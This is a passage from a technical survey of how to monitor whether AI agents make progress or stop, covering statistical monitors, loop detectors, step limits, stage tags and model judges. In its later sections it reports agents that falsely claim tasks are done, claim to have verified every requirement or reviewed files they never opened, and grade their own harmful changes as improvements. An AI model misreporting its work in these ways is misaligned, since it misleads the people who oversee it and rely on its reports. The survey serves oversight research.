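In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that can check after every step without this problem. It tests a barrier certificate B for systems with random disturbances. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B.

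The method works like a series of bets against the certificate, with a starting stake of 1. Before each step, the monitor chooses a number λ of zero or more, using only what has happened so far. If B then changes by δ, the monitor multiplies the stake by 1 + λδ, so the stake grows when B rises and shrinks when it falls. If the certificate is valid, δ is zero or less on average, so the expected factor is at most 1 and the stake is not expected to grow. The monitor also keeps λ at or below 1/B so that the stake never becomes negative, since B cannot fall by more than its current value. Statisticians call the running product an e-process.

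If the certificate is valid, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. For a false-alarm level of 5%, the threshold is 20. To see why, suppose the betting stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. The expected stake is still at most 1, but it would be above 20 × 0.05 = 1 if the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%. The limit holds for the whole run, however often the monitor checks.

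Cao and colleagues tested this on simulated systems, with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. For two valid certificates and a 5% level, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. They also tested two invalid certificates. The alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of the starting states for the certificate that a new disturbance had made invalid, and from 79% for the one that was wrong from the start.

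Cao and colleagues then used the monitor on a simulated robot arm with a pretrained controller. With faults such as rotated commands, the arm left its safe area in 83 of 180 runs. When the alarm triggered an emergency stop, this fell to 19. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults. To get early warnings, they had lowered the alarm threshold at the start of each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left the area within 40 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. The robot completed 12 of 180 tasks without the stop and 10 with it, and only an update to the controller raised this to 101.

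### From barriers to ranks

A barrier certificate is the wrong test for progress, because an agent that does nothing satisfies it. If B never changes, every factor is 1 and the stake stays at 1. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) defines separate certificates for agents, one for staying within safe limits and one for reaching a verified goal, because a system can remain safe by stalling.

Cao and colleagues did not test ranks, but one change adapts their bets. The hypothesis under test becomes "at every step until the job is done, the rank falls by at least ε on average". The factor becomes

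1 + λ(change + ε).

If the hypothesis is true, the change plus ε averages zero or less, so the expected factor is at most 1 and Ville's inequality still applies.

Suppose λ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and the false-alarm level is 5%. The company then expects the agent to finish at least one module every ten steps on average. Each step that leaves the rank unchanged multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. If the rank never changes, the stake is about 19.6 after 61 steps and about 20.6 after 62, which triggers the alarm. Finishing a module multiplies the stake by 0.55, and breaking one multiplies it by 1.55.

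| What the agent does | When the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| Finishes a module every 10th step | Never; the job is done at step 120 |
| Never changes the rank | Step 62 |
| Finishes a module every 20th step | Step 155, with seven modules done |
| Finishes five modules in five steps, then gets stuck | Step 128 |
| Breaks and repairs module 3 forever | Never |

The agent that finishes a module every 20th step would complete the job at step 240. The alarm is still correct, because the agent works at half the required speed, but it shows only that the agent is slow. The agent that finishes five modules at once builds up credit, so the monitor needs 123 more steps instead of 62 to detect that it is stuck.

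The last row is a serious failure because each break and repair together multiply the stake by 1.55 × 0.55, or about 0.85, so the stake shrinks while the agent achieves nothing. A smaller bet of λ = 0.1 fixes this, since the two factors then multiply to about 1.01 and the alarm sounds after 577 steps. The 5% limit on false alarms holds for any permitted λ, but λ determines which failures the monitor can detect and how quickly. Cao and colleagues adjust λ during the run and stop betting while recent changes are favourable, which also prevents a good start from building up so much credit.

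The stake must never become negative, so the company also needs a limit on how far the rank can fall in one step. With λ = 0.5, that limit is 2. If one step could finish all twelve modules, λ could be at most about 0.084 at the start, and at that value an idle agent would trigger the alarm only after 358 steps.

The 5% limit applies only to agents that meet the hypothesis at every step. An agent that spends its first 70 steps replacing the date library is certain to trigger the alarm.

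### What silence shows

If no alarm sounds, the agent may be making progress, but the run may also be too short or λ badly chosen. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies similar tests to language-model agents, using the scores another model gives each step. Its starting hypothesis is that the agent's final answer will be correct, so the lack of an alarm means only that the monitor has not rejected that hypothesis. It estimates the test from earlier runs with known outcomes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that such estimates weaken the guarantee, which then holds only with high probability over the choice of those runs.

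Sadhuka and colleagues mention that a user can swap the two hypotheses, which is necessary for showing progress. The monitor must then reject the hypothesis that the rank does not fall on average at any step. The stake now has to grow when the rank falls, so each step multiplies it by 1 − λ × change. With λ = 0.5, each finished module multiplies the stake by 1.5 and an idle step leaves it unchanged. Seven finished modules bring the stake to about 17 and eight bring it to about 26. If the agent breaks nothing, the monitor can therefore reject "no progress on average" at the 5% level after the eighth module.

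Showing that the agent is fast enough is harder. The monitor must then reject the hypothesis that the rank never falls by more than 0.1 per step on average, and the factor becomes 1 − λ(change + 0.1). With λ = 0.5, a finished module multiplies the stake by 1.45 and an idle step multiplies it by 0.95. An agent that finishes a module every fifth step, twice the required speed, completes all twelve with a stake of only about 7. No other fixed λ would bring the stake to 20, because the job is too short to provide that much evidence.

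Even a rejection is only evidence that the rank was falling on average at one or more of the steps the agent has already taken. It doesn't show that the rank was falling on average at all of them, or that it will be at the next one. If module 9 depends on a database that no longer exists, the agent can finish the first eight modules, bring the stake to 26, and never finish another module.

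## Repeated states, state changes and step limits as signals

Most agent monitors have no ranking function to check, so they look for signs that a run is making no progress, such as the same command repeated over and over, and stop the run after a fixed number of steps. For some programs, one of these signs proves that the run is making no progress.

A record alone can never refute the claim that a run eventually ends, but a repeated state can if the program is deterministic, meaning that each state has exactly one possible next state. Suppose a monitor records the same state at steps 12 and 20. Step 21 must then match step 13, step 22 must match step 14, and so on, so the program repeats the same eight steps forever. The repeat also rules out every ranking function, because the rank would have to be lower at step 20 than at step 12, but a function gives the same state the same value.

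The argument also requires that the program be closed, meaning that nothing outside it affects what it does next, and that the monitor compare the whole state.

### Loop detectors for ordinary programs

Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues applied this argument to programs that freeze in *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt*. A user who suspects an infinite loop attaches Jolt to the running program, and Jolt records what each pass through the loop writes to memory. If two consecutive passes leave the same values, Jolt reports an infinite loop and offers to jump to the code after it. One test program, ctags, searches a line of code for closing quotation marks. A bug made it start each search at the beginning of the line instead of where the last search had ended, so it kept finding the same marks.

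Jolt detected seven of eight real infinite loops, each in under a second. It missed the loop in indent, a program that tidies source code, because indent added another invisible character to its output on every pass. Its state therefore never repeated, even though the program was making no progress.

Sometimes a monitor must ignore part of the state to detect a repeat. The search tool grep printed colour codes on each pass of its loop, which changed counters inside a system library. Jolt detected the loop only because Carbin and colleagues had configured it to ignore library changes that the program never reads. But Jolt may raise a false alarm about a program that is waiting for another thread (a part of the program that runs at the same time) to change a value.

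*Looper* (Burnim, Jalbert and colleagues, 2009) could already detect some infinite loops whose states never repeat. One example is a loop that runs as long as x is not 3 and y is above 0. Each pass replaces x with the last digit of x² + 2 and adds 1 to y. From x = 6 and y = 1, x alternates between 8 and 6 while y keeps rising, so the pair never repeats. After observing two passes, Looper can prove that x = 6 with a positive y always leads to x = 8 with a positive y, and vice versa. Both cases keep the loop running, so it never ends.

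Looper found the infinite loop in all three Java programs it was tried on and gave no false warnings, though three programs are a small test. In the text editor jEdit, a search for the beginning of a line kept finding the same empty match and adding it to a list. The list grew forever, but Looper could ignore it because the list didn't affect whether the loop continued.

*EndWatch* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied checks for repeated states to much larger programs. It handles each loop separately, in one of two ways. For loops with simple arithmetic, it works out before the program runs when a state must recur. For example, one loop adds 1 to i when i is below 50, subtracts 1 otherwise, and ends only if i reaches 100. Starting from 0, i climbs to 50 and then alternates between 49 and 50. EndWatch derives the condition i = 49 and inserts a check for it into the program.

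For other loops, EndWatch inserts a monitor that records a hash of the variables that can affect whether the loop ends. A hash is a short value that almost certainly differs if the variables' values differ. Recording every pass would be too slow, so the monitor records one pass in 100 for the first 10,000 passes and less often after that. A separate tool then runs the program on many generated inputs.

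EndWatch detected 208 of 238 programs with infinite loops, or 87%. It detected 116 of these with the conditions worked out beforehand and 92 with the monitors. UAutomizer, the best of six other tools, detected 160, or 67%. EndWatch also detected 18 of 20 known infinite-loop security flaws in real software. The other two were in library files that it couldn't modify.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for unknown bugs in five large projects, where automatic testing had produced 7,187 inputs that made programs run past a time limit. EndWatch found only four infinite-loop bugs among them. Many of these inputs could share a bug, and EndWatch misses some loops, so we can't infer how many of the runs would have ended. Still, the result suggests that a timeout alone is weak evidence of an infinite loop.

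The accuracy of this check depends on which variables the monitor compares. If it leaves out a variable that affects how the run ends, it can report a repeat when the state has actually changed. It can also miss a real loop by including a variable that has no effect on the ending, such as a counter.

### Why the proof fails for an agent

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same state can lead to different actions. Suppose an agent keeps returning to exactly the same state and has a 10% chance each time of trying something else. About 12% of such agents are still repeating themselves after 20 rounds (0.9²⁰), and about one in 38,000 after 100 rounds. Even after 20 identical rounds, such an agent will almost certainly leave the loop eventually.

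Even without the randomness, the full state would not repeat, because the record the model reads grows every round. A monitor could leave the record out of the comparison, as Looper did with jEdit's list. But jEdit's list had no effect on whether the loop continued, whereas the record affects everything the model does. For example, a model that reads the same error message three times may change its approach because of the repetition.

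The proof comes closest to working for what Macedo calls the Ralph loop, a script that restarts the agent each turn with the same prompt and an empty record. Everything the agent needs to remember is in files. If the files are identical at the start of two turns, the agent is in the same state both times, apart from chance and changes in the outside world.

The outside world does change, though. An agent that starts a slow job on another computer may check every minute whether it has finished. It may send the same request and get the same answer thirty times before the answer changes and it carries on. A monitor that flags repeated states would raise a false alarm here, as Jolt can when a program is waiting for another thread.

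Repetition is still useful evidence. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) studied a language model that acted on observations of its surroundings, and found a correlation of −0.69 between repetitive action loops and success. The correlation doesn't show that loops cause failure, since a harder problem could produce both. However, noise in the observations was associated with fewer loops and, at moderate levels, with more success. That would make sense if identical observations tend to produce identical actions.

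A new state, on the other hand, is poor evidence that the agent has advanced. The state of indent was new on every pass, and an agent can keep producing new states without getting closer to its goal.

### Detectors in agent software

Detectors for agents compare much less than the whole state. They mostly use four kinds of input, and each can lead a detector to flag an agent that is making progress or miss one that is stuck. The limits in this table are illustrative.

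| Input | Typical rule: raise an alarm if… | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of recent tool calls | the same call occurs three times in the last 20 | The agent is polling a slow job | The agent repeats a failed search in slightly different words |
| Similarity of successive outputs | two drafts in a row mean almost the same as the one before | A one-word correction reverses the answer | The agent alternates between two wrong answers |
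| Size of edits | fewer than five lines change in 30 steps | The agent is rereading files to find a bug that takes one line to fix | The agent keeps switching between two ways of handling dates |
| Task score | no test goes from failing to passing in 40 steps | The agent spends 55 steps replacing a library | The agent breaks and repairs module 3 forever |

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector for repeated tool calls. It hashes the name and arguments of each call, keeps the 20 most recent hashes, and catches a repeated call within three repetitions. The developers added it after agents kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. Their existing step limit was too coarse to catch this.

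A hash of the call alone leaves out the result. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a loop only if both the call and the result match those of an earlier step, ignoring differences in formatting. In one example, an agent must count clusters of servers on a grid by finding unvisited servers and marking them as visited. It runs the same search three times without marking the server it finds, so it gets the same coordinates each time.

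Comparing results avoids a false alarm when a slow job reports 40% and then 45%, but not when it reports "running" twice. *DeLoop* argues that a repeated call with a repeated result adds no new information. This is true for the grid, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it, but an agent that checks a job at eleven and again at noon learns from the second "running" that the job still hasn't finished. Rereading an unchanged file can also help because, as Macedo points out, models make the least use of material deep inside a long context.

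Agents that operate a computer through its screen need other rules. *CANDID* (2026) flags repeated scrolling or waiting, repeated typing of the same text, and cycles of two to four actions. The last rule could miss a cycle of five actions, and scrolling through a long document could trigger the first. To reduce false alarms, CANDID then asks a language model whether the next action would continue a loop without progress. It doesn't show the model the rule's evidence, so that the model's answer is independent.

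Similarity detectors use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can measure how far one draft is from the next. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) first looks for a repeated sequence of calls, then uses embeddings to check whether their content is also similar. An agent that reads, converts and tests one module after another would repeat the same sequence of calls, but with different content each time.

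The size of an edit is probably the weakest of these signals, because an agent can make a large edit without making progress or solve the whole task with a small one.

A task score tracks the goal more closely, and a small change to the rule prevents the miss in the table. The monitor can require a new record, meaning more passing modules than at any earlier point in the run, so breaking and repairing module 3 no longer counts as progress. If the agent must set a record every 40 steps until the job is done, the earlier limit of 480 steps holds even if modules that once passed later fail. The monitor would still raise the false alarm about the library, and the score still depends on the quality of the tests.

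### Step limits and budgets

Only a step limit guarantees that a run will end, because each of the other detectors can miss a run that goes on forever. A step limit works because the number of steps left is a ranking function, though a trivial one that falls with every step, whatever the agent does.

A dollar budget works the same way, as long as every step costs at least some fixed minimum. If the agent could repeat a free action, the budget would stop falling and the run could continue forever.

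A tight step limit can stop an agent just before it finishes, while a generous one lets a stuck agent waste many steps. Adding a detector for stuck agents to a generous limit can reduce that waste, and the limit still ends the run if the detector misses one. If the harness relied on the detector alone, a stuck agent that it missed could run indefinitely.

### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

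*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* tests a combination of this kind. One model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises it, for up to six rounds. The loop stops early if the distance in meaning between successive drafts is below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. A fuller version also has a model score each draft and stops when the score no longer rises.

The proof that the loop halts relies only on the six-round limit, not on the drafts converging. In the tests, the distances shrank on average, but they shrank at every round in only about 5% of runs.

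The main test used 60 questions that require facts from several texts. The baseline always ran six rounds and scored 0.670 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the meaning stops changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always stop after three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Keep the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
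| Full version, with every draft scored | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the best-scoring round with hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

Stopping when the meaning settled saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of more than 0.02 compared with six rounds. The full version ran fewer rounds than the six-round loop but used more than twice as many tokens, because scoring every draft took so many.

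On these questions, a lower limit on rounds would have worked better than a similarity detector. Always stopping after three rounds saved more than the detector at about the same quality, and keeping the first draft saved the most of any practical rule and gave the best results. The paper notes that the answers are short and that a single draft is often enough, so longer tasks might give a different result.

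One run shows that drafts can settle before their scores peak. The question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera, and the first four drafts scored 0.54, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.62. The loop stopped there because the meaning had barely changed for two rounds, but a later draft would have scored 0.66. The gap is small and the scorer is noisy, so the later draft may not have been better. The same noise probably accounts for some of the 0.115 gained with hindsight, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

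### Limits that don't cover the whole loop

A step limit works only if it applies to everything that can repeat. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for agent software that lacks such a limit. It defines an infinite agentic loop as a path through the software that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents with no effective limit. Popular toolkits for building agents offer limits, but developers can leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place.

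Suppose the company gives its conversion agent ten turns for each attempt at a module, and a reviewing program sends rejected work back for another attempt. Each rejection resets the number of turns left to ten, and nothing limits the number of attempts. If the reviewer never accepts the work, the run never ends, even though every attempt stays within ten turns. If the company also allows at most five attempts, each module takes at most 50 turns.

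The IAL-Scan tool reads a project's code without running it. It builds a graph of which parts can trigger which others, including connections that a toolkit makes implicitly, and searches for cycles. It keeps the cycles that make costly calls or add to stored data, then checks whether some limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit. For example, when the model returns an empty reply in one assistant published by NVIDIA, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries.

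Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public projects. Code analysis produced 340 candidates, and a language model reduced these to 74 findings. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six had a limit that the tool missed, such as a toolkit's default setting. The most common problem, with 17 cases, was retrying after an error without a cap.

Under 1% of the projects had a confirmed failure, but the true share is higher. Just by checking the alerts of two other methods, the reviewers found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. However, "confirmed" means that nothing in the code reliably stops the loop, not that anyone saw it run forever. In most of these programs, the model will usually stop calling tools on its own.

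IAL-Scan is designed to exclude loops that have a limit but achieve nothing, because they can't be identified from the code alone. If the conversion agent has a properly placed limit of 500 steps and uses all of them to switch between two ways of handling dates, IAL-Scan won't flag the loop.

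## Progress reported by the agent or judged by another model

Most popular agent frameworks normally end a run when the model indicates that it has finished. IAL-Scan doesn't treat this kind of exit as a limit, because it depends on the model's output. The model's indication is a self-report, meaning the agent's own statement of how far it has got or whether it is done. Self-reports take almost no extra computation and are available for any task, including tasks with no acceptance tests. The usual alternative is to have a second model judge the agent's work, which takes more computation but doesn't leave the agent to grade itself.

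### How agent frameworks decide to stop

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines where the signal to stop comes from in 17 widely used frameworks. In 13 it comes from the model, and in three it comes from the framework's own code. The documentation for the last one, CrewAI, lists a cap on steps but doesn't cover how a run normally ends. The sample is not random, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate for all agent software.

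Frameworks use different signals to end a run. CAMEL's loop ends when a reply contains a fixed phrase meaning that the task is done, and smolagents gives the model a tool for submitting its final answer. In the toolkits from OpenAI and Anthropic, the run ends as soon as the model replies without calling a tool, so the model doesn't have to claim that it has finished. An agent that stops to list the remaining work therefore ends its run in the same way as one that has completed the job. OpenHands, a coding agent that Wang and colleagues examined separately, gives a run that ends this way the status "finished", which its code defines as having completed the task, although the code has another status for agents that are stuck.

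A framework that uses its own code to decide when to stop doesn't necessarily have better evidence of progress than one that relies on a model. LlamaIndex and Dify stop on an event or condition that the developer defines, which could be a passed test. Semantic Kernel stops after a set number of rounds, five by default, whether or not the work is done.

### Stage reports during a task

One run on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, required the agent to raise a connection's speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The model declared the task done when the measured speed was 27.5, and the run ended.

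This kind of completion signal covers only the end of a run. To test reports throughout a run, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the benchmark's telecom tasks requiring the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag naming one of four stages: it still needs information, it is ready to act, it has changed something but not finished, or the task is complete. They found the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the simulated system and reading the system's state. The state doesn't distinguish the first two stages, so they accepted either of those tags before the agent had acted.

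Eleven models ran all 114 tasks. Four included the tag in about 10% of their messages or fewer, which makes their reports useless to a monitor whatever the tags contain. The other seven almost always included it. The table shows how often the tags were correct for those seven and for Claude Opus 5, which has results for 106 tasks.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
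| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 54% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often wrapped their replies in a data format that hid the tag from the scoring program. The table includes these hidden tags. If it excluded them, GPT-6 Astra would score zero at every stage, and a harness that could not detect them would have received no reports from it.

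The first five models in the table did worst in the middle of the task. Of their wrong tags there, 82–90% were for a stage the model had already left, and the rest were for completion. A harness that relied on these tags would mostly record the agent as not having started when it was already changing things. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 31% in the first fifth of the mid-task stretch to 5% in the last fifth, even though the correct tag stayed the same. Other things change as a conversation goes on, so this doesn't show that length alone caused the drop.

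The newest models make their mistakes at the end of a task. GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint but reported completion at fewer than half of the checkpoints where the task was done, and every wrong tag there named an earlier stage. It never reported completion on tasks where the correct outcome was to transfer the customer to a human, even after the transfer (0 of 18 checkpoints). On the other tasks, it never reported completion before the customer had written something like "it works" (0 of 42). It may be reading "complete" as "the customer agrees that the problem is solved", which is sensible. However, Wang and colleagues detected the customers' confirmations only by keywords, and they don't claim to have found the cause.

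For most jobs, reporting completion late does less harm than reporting it early, because a late report only adds a few steps while an early one ends the job before it is finished. But neither error shows up reliably in the final result. For example, one GPT-5.5 run succeeded even though both of its mid-task tags were wrong.

### Reports that never arrive

Nobody controls where the checkpoints fall in a natural conversation, so Wang and colleagues built a second test, StageIF, from 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. The correct answer is fixed before the model replies. In one scenario, a user wants to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. The script stops after the meeting has moved but before the notifications are sent, and the model has to write the next reply, which should report that work remains. The model can fail by calling the next tool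 without reporting, leaving the report out, formatting it wrongly or naming the wrong stage.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison were right more often once the task was finished than at the three earlier checkpoints, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right 98% of the time at the end but only 1–22% of the time at the earlier checkpoints. The exception was GPT-5.5, which was right 54% of the time at the end and 35–58% of the time earlier.

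Reporting the wrong stage caused most of the mid-task errors on τ²-bench but few of the errors here. The models mostly omitted the report or went straight to the next tool call. Going straight to the next call may not harm the user, who gets the notifications sooner, but it leaves the harness without a report. Claude Opus 5 was right 99% of the time at StageIF's final checkpoint, but 64% of the time after completion on τ²-bench. A developer therefore can't use a model's reporting errors on one kind of task to correct for its errors on another.

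### Attempts to fix the reports

Telling the models the stage didn't help much. On the six models with a clear gap between earlier and final checkpoints, it closed at most about a sixth of the gap. The models also gave a fixed tag less reliably than the changing one, even though a fixed tag requires no knowledge of the stage. Both results suggest that working out the stage was not the main difficulty.

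A reminder placed just before the reply raised scores by at most 9 points. It reduced missing reports, but the models called a tool instead of reporting as often as before. Letting the models reason before answering changed scores by −12.5 to +7.5 points, depending on the model. The models can follow some reporting rules, since they complied 99% of the time when the rule applied only to the final reply.

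Asking about the stage in a separate question worked far better for missing reports. The models named the correct stage in 98% of 2,654 such questions, although the correct answer was always "needs information". But in all 820 cases where a model had already claimed completion too early, it claimed completion again when asked this way. A monitor can therefore ask again to recover a missing self-report, but not to check one the model has already given.

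Wang and colleagues also removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle that step. The task was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%. Some models may have meant, correctly, that they had nothing left to do, but the harness would still have treated the report as meaning that the task was complete. If a company split its conversion job between two agents, each could report completion on the assumption that the other was handling module 12.

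In the last test, eight models carried out the scenarios in a simulated environment that recorded whether both steps had actually happened. Four versions of the harness used different stopping rules.

| How the harness decides to stop | Runs that finished the task |
|---|---|
| It reads the stage tag, and stops if the tag is missing | 41% |
| It hands over to the user whenever the agent replies without calling a tool | 54% |
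| It reads the environment and tells the agent to continue | 41% |
| The same, but it also lets the agent use default values | 81% |

Under the first rule, missing tags ended 23% of the runs, and false claims of completion ended under 2%. Under the second rule, 45.5% of the runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted and the user had nothing to add. The prompts also differed between the first two versions, so the rule alone may not explain the 13-point difference between them. In the last two rows, the harness read the task's true state, so it never stopped a run because of a false report. Reading the true state doesn't get a stuck agent moving again, though, and 59% of the runs stalled in the row without permission to fill in missing details.

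### Agents that declare success after failing

The models were instructed to add stage tags and often failed to do so. Agents claim to have completed tasks without being instructed to, and Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often these claims are false. A false success is a run in which the agent declares the task complete but the state of the environment shows that it is not. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database contains no refund.

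The larger dataset has 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by eight models, and 1,730 of those runs failed. In 616 of the failed runs (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs), the agent's last message claimed success. Advani identified these claims by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been processed", and a human reader agreed with the result in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain in its written reasoning why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

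In airline and retail tasks, just under half of the failures were false successes, but in telecom tasks only 3% were. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks can check the phone and tell the agent if it still doesn't work. That would explain the difference, but telecom is the only set of tasks with this kind of check, and it contains just 15 false successes.

The other dataset comes from AppWorld, where agents handle email, payments and shopping through simulated apps and write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such an entry. This figure covers only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail". Two other designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so their entries did not show whether a run had succeeded. The models are also old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

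More recent agents still make false claims. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, 35 of which ended with a final report. All 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement. In three of those runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy during its checks but blamed something else, such as a bug in its own test program, and the item it dismissed later failed the official test. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A monitor could catch this failure without a model, by comparing the list of required files with the files the agent opened.

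Training may do little to discourage false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. In one run the agent admitted the error, and in the other it claimed to have delivered the clips. Both agents later got permission and delivered them, and both received the full reward because the reward program checked only the final state. This is a single case, but any reward based only on the outcome would also fail to penalize false reports made along the way.

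### Whether another model can detect the false claims

Advani gave 295 of the τ²-bench runs to five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. For each run, the judge reported its confidence that the agent had completed the task. Advani also varied the prompt, leaving out the agent's closing message in one version and everything the agent had said in another. Other versions had the judge work through a checklist or go through the run turn by turn.

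The main score is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | Best score with any prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.54 |

A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. Advani also compared how many false successes each method finds when people can review only the most suspicious runs.

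| Share of runs flagged | Found by the best judge | Found by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 51% |
| 10% | 13% | 72% |
| 20% | 25% | 89% |

This second table exaggerates the difference. At the 10% level, 58% of the judge's flags were correct, against 50% of the classifier's, even though the classifier found a larger share of the false successes. That couldn't happen if both had flagged 10% of the same set of runs. The figures only make sense if about 45% of the judge's test runs were false successes, against about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs would then find only about 22% of the false successes. The scores of 0.64 and 0.83 are a better comparison because they don't depend on the share of false successes, and they show the judge behind by a smaller margin.

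The AppWorld test of the judges has a more serious problem. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed the task in 100 false successes and 100 runs in which the agent had honestly reported failure. The right answer is "no" for all 200, so a judge that always gave that answer with the same confidence would score exactly 0.5. GPT-4o's 0.54 is therefore not evidence that it failed to recognise failures.

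Such a comparison can show whether judges trust an agent more when it claims success. On τ²-bench, all five judges, with every prompt, were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. This is partly reasonable, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. Confident wording also can't fully explain the low scores, because removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

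The word-counting classifier scored only about 0.69 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. At the 10% level, half of its alarms were false. It also learns how a particular set of agents tends to write when they are wrong, so it could miss errors by an agent with a different style. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs people should look at, and suggests checking the environment directly when more is at stake.

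### One agent and three evaluators

Advani's judges had to decide whether a job was done. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) ask whether each change made things better, which matters more for a progress monitor.

Park and Choi's agent edited a website to get as many visitors as possible to sign up. A program simulated the visitors and calculated the number of signups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up, and the length of the text. The agent could not see this program or its results. The two ran on separate networks, and before each run the researchers confirmed that the agent could not reach secret text stored beside the simulator.

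In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted it or rolled it back. There were three evaluators:

- The agent's own verdict on its change.
- A stronger model, which read the agent's summary, every file, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions can reduce signups.
- An outside evaluator, which accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

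Each of the three evaluators controlled three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups did not rise in 30 of them (56%). The table gives totals over each evaluator's 18 cycles, calculated from the published rates. The signup figures are averages over each evaluator's three runs, which started at about 33.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted without any improvement | Improvements rejected | Highest signups | Final signups |
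|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 18 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95 | 77 |
| The stronger model | 9 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100 | 87 |
| The outside evaluator | 8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113 | 113 |

In one run where the agent judged its own progress, for example, it removed two steps from the signup process, rewrote the landing page and then removed a verification step, and signups rose from 33 to 104. It then added a line about other satisfied users, then an email field, then a customer's testimonial. These additions are standard marketing advice, but each lowered signups, leaving them at 91. The agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

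The stronger model did better, but 4 of the 9 changes it accepted (44%) reduced signups. One of these, a new banner with a list of benefits, reduced signups by 23 because it made the page larger. The model was not simply too lenient, since it also rejected three changes that raised signups. Overall, it accepted 5 of 8 improvements and 4 of 10 harmful changes, a difference that could easily be chance.

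Park and Choi then gave the same evaluators a task whose success could be checked directly from the files. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model now made no mistakes in accepting or rejecting changes. The agent still accepted every change it made, and was wrong in about half of the cases. In an earlier version of the experiment, the stronger model had received shortened files and no list of edits, and 17% of the changes it accepted on this task had made no progress. It no longer made these errors when it received the full files and the list of edits.

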